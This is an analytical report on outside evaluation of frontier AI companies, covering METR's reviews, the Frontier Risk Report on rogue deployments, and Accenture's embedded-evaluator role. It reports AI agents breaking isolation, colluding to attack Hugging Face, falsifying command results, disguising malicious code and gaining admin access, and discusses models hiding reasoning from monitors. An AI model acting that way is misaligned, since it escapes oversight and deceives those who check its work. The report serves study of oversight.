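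METR wanted to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. METR could gather direct evidence on the first question by giving Opus 5.5 difficult research tasks. To answer the second, an evaluator would need the company's records or its staff's account of the past few months, because a speedrun score can't establish how the company had been working.

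METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic therefore had more influence over the wording than if it could only check for trade secrets. METR presumably found nothing false in the version it approved, but readers can't tell which sentences came from Anthropic.

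Anthropic used the evaluation in two places. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it tells customers that external evaluators including METR tested the model before release. In its *System Card* (2026), it writes that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". But METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent with" is accurate if METR found nothing that contradicted Anthropic, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had confirmed the result.

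Six weeks later METR published a much deeper study of Anthropic, using internal data supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI was much of the reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain and covers only one type of task, so it doesn't directly contradict the September summary, but it suggests that ten days of model testing was a poor way to find out how fast a company was moving.

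### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried to get beyond testing one model at a time. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and in May it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers the AI agents these companies use internally, which may be more capable than any that are publicly available.

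Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

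The report asks whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: whether the agents were capable of harmful actions.
- Motive: whether they might attempt them.
- Opportunity: whether an attempt would get past the company's security and monitoring.

It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make such deployments very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

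The grade of execution varied across this evidence. METR could learn a good deal about means by running its own evaluations of the shared models. Opportunity depends on each company's safeguards, and much of what METR knew about those came from the companies. Anthropic was a partial exception, because a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of its monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

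The companies had less power over this report than OpenAI had over the Sol evaluation. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR also stated publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

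METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, but if a fifth had read an alarming private report and withdrawn, the public would not have known. METR flagged redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. Even without editorial control, a company can make a claim easier to dismiss by redacting the evidence for it.

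METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, although customers choosing between them and regulators deciding which to inspect first would want those comparisons.

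### Money, free access and staff

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do give it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR also uses these for research and engineering, so they benefit it beyond the evaluations. The paper doesn't give their value, so a reader can't tell whether they save METR a few thousand dollars a year or several million.

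METR's income comes from donors, and it has enough that it doesn't need a developer's fee. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND (RAND, 2024). In August 2026 METR's *Updates* listed commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, for work that included studying autonomous capabilities, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents. METR had about 35 employees at around that time, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so the commitments come to roughly $2 million per employee. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, said that METR was short of talented researchers, not money.

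El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's donors. Other donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. METR says it refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. The rule on employees is important because someone with shares worth millions could otherwise fund the evaluator of their own company. El Destape's description of the policy doesn't mention outside investors or former employees who kept their shares.

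METR has closer ties to AI developers through its staff. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and other staff have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These links don't show that METR softened a finding, but METR could answer Sacks better by publishing which staff still hold shares in which companies than by listing their past employers.

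METR also labels each evaluation on its website as a "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 model evaluations listed from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release their models' weights for anyone to download. METR didn't need permission to test those models, but it could test them only after release.

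### Whether evaluators who need goodwill serve the companies

Donors cannot buy METR access to unreleased models. As one reader commented on the Frontier Risk Report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Some critics conclude that outside evaluation mostly helps AI companies. Donors pay for the work, so the companies get expert testing for free and can mention it when they launch a model. The companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and they can ignore the findings. The critics also object that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer ought to show that it is safe. If an outsider finds nothing in ten days, the public may take that as approval.

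Government testers have some of the same problems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards within six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that such testing has limited value if companies have no obligation to act on it, an objection that would apply even to an evaluator with no ties to a developer.

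Part of METR's reply is that it isn't an auditor, which it has long said. It presents its agreements with companies as pilots for something stronger. It stands by the conclusions of the Frontier Risk Report despite the compromises it describes there. Its president, Chris Painter, says METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being".

Some of its publications support him. METR told the public that Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested, days or weeks before many customers could use Sol. In November it complained publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal. An evaluator that cared only about goodwill would probably have kept quiet. These cases show that METR sometimes publishes unwelcome findings, but not how often it decides against publishing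 one, and METR itself says it has left out unflattering claims.

Defenders of outside evaluation add that a law requiring independent tests would be useless if nobody knew how to run them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and auditors could learn from METR's experience what access to request and which contract terms cause trouble. This is a good reason to run pilots, provided they lead to stronger terms. If developers can still edit the text in the pilot for each new model, the critics' complaint will become more convincing every year.

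The terms have improved in at least one case. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's and waived its right to block their publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's permission to publish.

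## Working from the developer's records: METR's reviews and the Hugging Face investigation

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its conclusion about the model's risk depended partly on results from OpenAI. In other projects, METR ran none of the tests. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed experiments by OpenAI and several risk reports by Anthropic, and in August 2026 it helped reconstruct a hacking incident from transcripts OpenAI supplied.

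All of these were records reviews under the grades of execution. A reviewer can examine many experiments this way, because reading an experiment's results takes far less time than repeating it. But the reviewer can only read what the developer provides.

### Three purposes of an outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, groups outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation assessments check whether the developer ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions. Robustness assessments test the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses. Supplementation assessments add expertise or staff the developer lacks, as when biologists design a test for a company that employs few biologists.

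None of these purposes determines who runs the test. For example, an assessor can confirm a developer's results in three ways. In a replication, the assessor reruns the developer's test. A methodology review involves reading the test's design to judge whether it measures the right thing, and a holistic review follows the developer's argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the model is safe. Only replication produces a new measurement, but a developer could truthfully say that an outsider had "confirmed" its results after any of the three.

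The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review can't catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test, and that the documents in a holistic review describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works under stress. Replication is also difficult because the assessor needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Filters on OpenAI's servers can't protect a model that runs on somebody else's computer, and a malicious user can train it further to remove its refusals. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried such training itself, aiming to make the model as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It then tested whether the model reached "High", a danger threshold in the company's safety policy, and concluded that it didn't.

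METR (2025) reviewed the method behind this claim. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. The transcripts and preliminary results came from an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account.

This timing helped METR influence the experiment, but METR's account lists no transcripts from gpt-oss-120b itself. METR relied on the published paper and OpenAI's explanations to check what OpenAI had done with its advice.

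Much of the biology claim depended on ProtocolQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might count as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the benchmark for faults, to train the model on material more like the benchmark, and to explain what results would put a model in the High category.

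OpenAI adopted the first two suggestions. It reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. It also added training examples in which o3 had deliberately put errors into biology protocols. The correction presumably lowered the scores, making it easier to conclude that the model was below High. METR had reason to want the extra training too, since a model might have scored low only because it had little practice at this kind of question.

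The two organisations never settled the threshold question. OpenAI replied that it decided through a "holistic process" involving test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore say that the experiment had improved, but not what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

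METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It counted five of the six as implemented and the sixth, about thresholds, as partially addressed. METR did not state in its post whether the model reached High. OpenAI had not asked it to judge whether releasing the weights was wise or to consider better-funded attackers. The threat model would not cover a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and released the result.

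METR's table adds up to eight implemented recommendations, while OpenAI counted nine. The total depends on how strictly each recommendation is judged. For example, METR had asked for graphs showing how performance changed with more computing power in the biology and hacking tests, and it counted this as implemented although OpenAI provided them for only one test. OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for additional evaluations and benchmarks. The gpt-oss model card lists the recommendations OpenAI implemented and those it didn't adopt. This list is more informative than a total, because one rejected test could matter more than eight accepted ones.

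OpenAI also limited METR to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 business days. A reviewer that believed the experiment needed six months of laboratory work could not have recommended that work under these rules.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it writes that its conclusions didn't change. The passage compared the draft paper with the published version to show how OpenAI had responded on thresholds. OpenAI regards unpublished drafts as confidential, which is normal for a company, but the deletion removed evidence on the main point METR and OpenAI had left unresolved.

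### Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning

In October 2025 METR published a review of the whole safety argument in Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low.

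For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal critique by another of its teams, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and interviewed employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, which no test of the model could have shown.

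One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to. In Anthropic's tests, the model tended to leave clear evidence when it attempted something like sabotaging an experiment. If the claim is right, people who read the model's written reasoning should notice it plotting. Anthropic added that a model deceptive enough to distort these results would probably have shown its motive in other ways.

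METR objected that a model might not need to write its plan down. It could act on a bad goal almost by instinct, as a person can steer a conversation without thinking through each step. Training could make this more likely if it discouraged the model from writing suspicious thoughts. METR also thought Anthropic should say how complex a task had to be before the claim applied.

These objections reduced METR's confidence only slightly. It marked the claim "mostly agree", and it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. But more transcripts of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement, because METR was worried about reasoning that never appears in a transcript.

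METR also objected to Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 often failed at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that made 1,000 attempts and took a vote. An evaluator running its own tests could have tried this, but METR was only reviewing. It explained that such a result would still fall far short of what sabotage requires.

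Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. The revisions resolved some of the original issues, and METR added some new ones. A reader who sees only the final report could therefore underestimate how many problems METR found.

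METR thought Anthropic's redactions were small and reasonable, but an important one hid some of the information about differences between the models that METR relied on when it agreed that the report's conclusion also held for Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described some of what it had removed, but readers still have to trust METR about the rest. METR also had to trust many of Anthropic's answers, so a developer determined to deceive a reviewer could probably have succeeded under this process.

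Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and the internal critique, but didn't endorse every concern in them. It thought more discussion might have resolved some disagreements. It published anyway because it considered the subject urgent.

### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and again supplied an unredacted copy, according to METR (2026).

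METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but it didn't think the report adequately supported the conclusion. One reason, which METR could find by reading, was that the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. This flaw didn't mean the risk was high, because Anthropic's conclusion could still be true.

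METR wrote two reviews of each of these reports, one of the version it first received and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to publish. For the May reviews, METR recommends the original. Readers who match a review to the wrong version of a report could credit METR with approving text it had criticised.

Anthropic's next report came out in August. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of the section on that risk in October and a review of the section on automated research in November.

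### Why the AI Assurance Levels don't show who ran a test

These reviews are hard to place on Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ in how much an auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks, while an AAL-2 audit takes months and adds internal documents, interviews and some repeated tests. At AAL-3 the auditor would take even less on trust and examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 and the highest level, AAL-4, infeasible in January 2026, so no one yet knows from practice how much time and access they would require.

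Brundage and colleagues want auditors to get more access at higher assurance levels (AALs). Depending on the audit, that access could include the model's internals, its training process, records of how the company used its computers, and minutes of decisions. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

METR's sabotage review included unredacted documents and interviews, which are typical of AAL-2, but METR didn't repeat any of Anthropic's tests for the review. Its evaluation of Sol was closer to AAL-1, although METR ran the main test itself. A higher-level audit can therefore involve less testing by the auditor than a lower-level one, so a report should state the audit's level and who ran each test separately.

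### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done and why.

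METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the investigators worked. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the data.

The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for what they wanted. OpenAI shared more data several times and let them speak to nine of its researchers in some depth.

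The investigators needed the transcripts to learn what happened in July. Even if they had been able to run the model again, it might have behaved differently. But the transcripts couldn't show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a new test could have shown.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. It also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A reader told only that outsiders had "investigated the incident" could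 easily assume they had examined all of this.

### How the investigators found out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but much of this arrived late on the last day.

OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This was a sensible way to find the agents that took part, but it left out much of what the others did. Estimating the share of agents that joined the attack from these transcripts would therefore probably give far too high a figure. With fuller data, METR estimated that about 700 out of 1,200 agents joined.

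The investigators tested how complete the set was by taking a random sample of messages from the board and searching the set for the agent that wrote each one. Financial auditors do something similar when they start from a delivery note and check that the sale appears in the company's books. Of the sampled messages, 15 were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the agent for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

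OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It chose these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. METR concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could reasonably be from about 86% to 97%.

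This check worked because the transcripts and the message board were separate records of the same events. METR had no comparable check for gpt-oss. If OpenAI had left the most worrying o4-mini transcripts out of the set it shared, METR could have found the rest genuine without learning that any were missing. Even the message-board check can't reveal agents that left no messages on the main board.

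Without the sampling, the investigators might have published after the second visit with less than a third of the relevant activity, though their draft warned that they could be missing important events. Earlier in August, they had proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing data and disclose the limits.

Several gaps remained even in the final records:

| Gap | What it could hide | What METR could find out |
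|---|---|---|
| Parts of many transcripts were missing because an agent's environment reset or the transcript ended early | What the agents did in those periods | The missing activity was probably under 10% of the total |
| Some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own commands | What those commands really did | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results, and the ones METR noticed were small, obvious tests |
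| Agents had gained administrator access by the time OpenAI copied the message board | Deleted or edited messages | METR saw only failed attempts, but had no transcripts from the last days before the copy |
| Transcripts gave times only for their start and end | The true order of events | METR estimated the times and compared them with 20 exact ones from OpenAI |
| Agents also communicated outside the main board | Plans made elsewhere | Searches of the transcripts suggested that this was a small share |

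The agents under investigation had written part of the record, including the falsified results, which is a problem auditors would recognise. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed nothing to contradict this.

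### Leaving the reading to AI agents

The three investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because most were very long, with many running to millions of tokens. They gave much of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, labelled what they found and wrote summaries. The investigators then checked selected passages.

These agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which were hard to check. The investigators ran 12 searches for particular behaviours across all the transcripts, but had no time to read much of the output from some of them, so they may have missed important evidence in the records.

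Sol was also an awkward choice for examining the evidence because it was one of the models under investigation, making up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description. METR found no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

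The investigators also depended on OpenAI to make Sol usable. Sol's safety filters initially interfered with their work because the transcripts were about hacking, and OpenAI had to switch the filters off. OpenAI also multiplied by ten the amount of text they could process per minute. A second AI model from another company might have caught some of Sol's mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to let that company's system read its confidential transcripts.

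METR considers the findings less certain than those of a simpler investigation that people could do by hand, but says an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Many transcripts and messages support the broad findings, such as the extensive cooperation between agents. An account of one agent's motives could depend on a single summary that nobody checked, so it deserves less weight.

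### What OpenAI could change

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions, apart from those noted in the report.

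OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admits that it worried a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, and drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators had not seen that report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's statements about its safeguards and repairs are therefore developer-reported, even though outsiders investigated the same incident.

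Charnock and colleagues consider the investigation an early embedded assessment and note its short duration and limited access. A fuller assessment would also cover which part of the training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would fix it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that could take weeks or months.

Outsiders did get to test some of OpenAI's safeguards two months later. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. In October, METR reported that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

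## Accenture at Anthropic: a dispute over who counts as independent

The Hugging Face investigators had to ask OpenAI for whatever they wanted to see. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company that also earns money helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. On the day Anthropic announced the choice, more than 100 researchers signed a letter setting out conditions that Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

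### From a pledge to an appointment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise in a 12 September essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, he committed Anthropic to giving an outside review team "ongoing access", desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to somebody else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

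Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic announced the appointment on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will test models and their safeguards, and assess alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. Anthropic promised evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", so that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this type of work.

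Anthropic was much less specific about publication. It wrote that embedded evaluators could report incidents and inform the public, but that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it. Readers know that Faculty's staff can question Anthropic's engineers, but not whether Faculty can publish a finding if Anthropic objects. Amodei's limits on redaction would presumably apply, though neither company seems to have published the contract.

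Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justified this by the task's importance and urgency. In the long term, it wants funding to come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it will use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR, which takes no payment from developers, was discussing a pilot that it would fund itself, and in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-like access. If METR and Faculty ever examine the same safeguard, readers could compare METR's report with Faculty's, which Anthropic paid for.

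The partnership is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's written statement that "Accenture will work with other AI developers in similar capacities."

### Accenture's business with Claude

Nine months earlier, in December 2025, the two companies had formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Anthropic (2025) described it as a dedicated practice built around Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on the model. On its website, Accenture now offers customers "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic.

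Accenture as a whole would lose little revenue if Anthropic left, so the usual worry that a paid evaluator will go easy on a client to keep its business is not a big concern there. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in equal payments of $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the 10% or 15% that worries accountants. But Faculty is a far smaller business, so the same money could matter a great deal to the people who write the reports.

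The joint business is a bigger problem. Accenture earns fees when companies adopt Claude, so a report that Claude's safeguards don't work would hurt both Anthropic and the Accenture consultants trying to sell Claude projects. Paying Faculty a flat fee or paying it from a government fund wouldn't change this.

The definitions from product testing lead to a similar conclusion, because Accenture's staff use Claude and build services on it. Accenture would struggle to count as a third party under ISO/IEC's standard, and it looks more like a Type C inspection body than a Type A one.

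Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships gives Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it still benefits if customers trust AI models in general.

Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge is relevant to testing safeguards in a bank's customer service system, for example, but less relevant to testing whether a model in training is deceiving its developers.

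### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, asked for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, this meant that frontier AI companies could not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no reward could depend on its findings.

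Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, and neither company has announced anything that ties Faculty's pay to its findings. But a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff is hard to call insignificant. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* made the same comparison in October.

The letter and the appointment came out on the same day, so the signatories may not have had Accenture in mind. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have answered the letter publicly, and Anthropic didn't respond when CNBC (2026) asked it for comment in October for an article about evaluators. The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's announcement, where it said that more evaluators would follow and that others should eventually provide the money. This partly addresses the worry about the fee, but not the one about the joint business.

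There is still a reasonable case for Accenture. METR is small, and a developer that releases a new model every few months may need more evaluators than the nonprofits can supply. Most large consulting and accounting firms now use AI models or help customers adopt them, so a strict ban on other business would exclude nearly all of them. The Forum's members evaluate AI themselves, so they could gain from a rule that keeps consultants out.

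Accenture could at least separate the two businesses. It could bar Faculty's evaluators from working on Claude sales, make sure their bonuses don't depend on those sales, and publish each year how much it earns from the joint group.

### What research on auditors has found

According to the plan for a common assessment fund that Tech Policy Press published in 2025, auditors' financial incentives "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes". Its main example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell many types of consulting to the public companies they audit, though those companies still pay for the audits. The restriction is close to the one requested in the open letter.

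Enron is only one case, and the wider evidence is more mixed. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outsider. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the company's accounts. No money changed hands, which suggests an evaluator can favour a client without thinking about the next contract. But the clients were imaginary, and an auditor might be more careful when a mistake could end in court.

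Two studies of consulting fees in real audits had different results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined about 3,000 American companies. Those that bought more consulting from their auditor, relative to the audit fee, were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined over 1,000 companies in financial trouble and found no significant link between consulting fees and whether the auditor warned that the company might fail. Neither study was an experiment, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts.

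The best experiment on who pays auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories over two years. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

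Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particle emissions, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the central pool would have achieved without the rechecks. An AI evaluation is also harder to recheck than a chimney measurement, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

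Anthropic could adopt the rechecks without waiting for a new funding system. It could let METR or another evaluator choose a random sample of Faculty's tests and repeat them.

### Four ways to pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" The answer depends on who pays the evaluator and who chooses it.

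| Who pays | Pressure this removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly (Accenture at Anthropic) | The evaluator doesn't need donors | The developer chooses the evaluator and can replace it |
| Philanthropic donors (METR) | A harsh report doesn't cost the evaluator a fee | Donors may have views or investments of their own and can stop giving; the developer still controls access |
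| A pooled industry fund | No single developer can choose or dismiss its evaluator | Developers together can press for lenient rules or stop contributing |
| A compulsory levy, distributed by a separate body | Developers can't withhold the money | Developers can lobby over the levy and over who runs the body; evaluators need that body's approval |

The plan in Tech Policy Press calls for a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to move on after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

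Anthropic's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, four times the top of that range, although some of it will go toward building capacity. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic pays its evaluator directly. The fund doesn't exist yet, and somebody would have to persuade competing companies to pay into it. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start it. The Forum's members are the developers, so the nonprofit in charge would need the freedom to choose evaluators the developers disliked.

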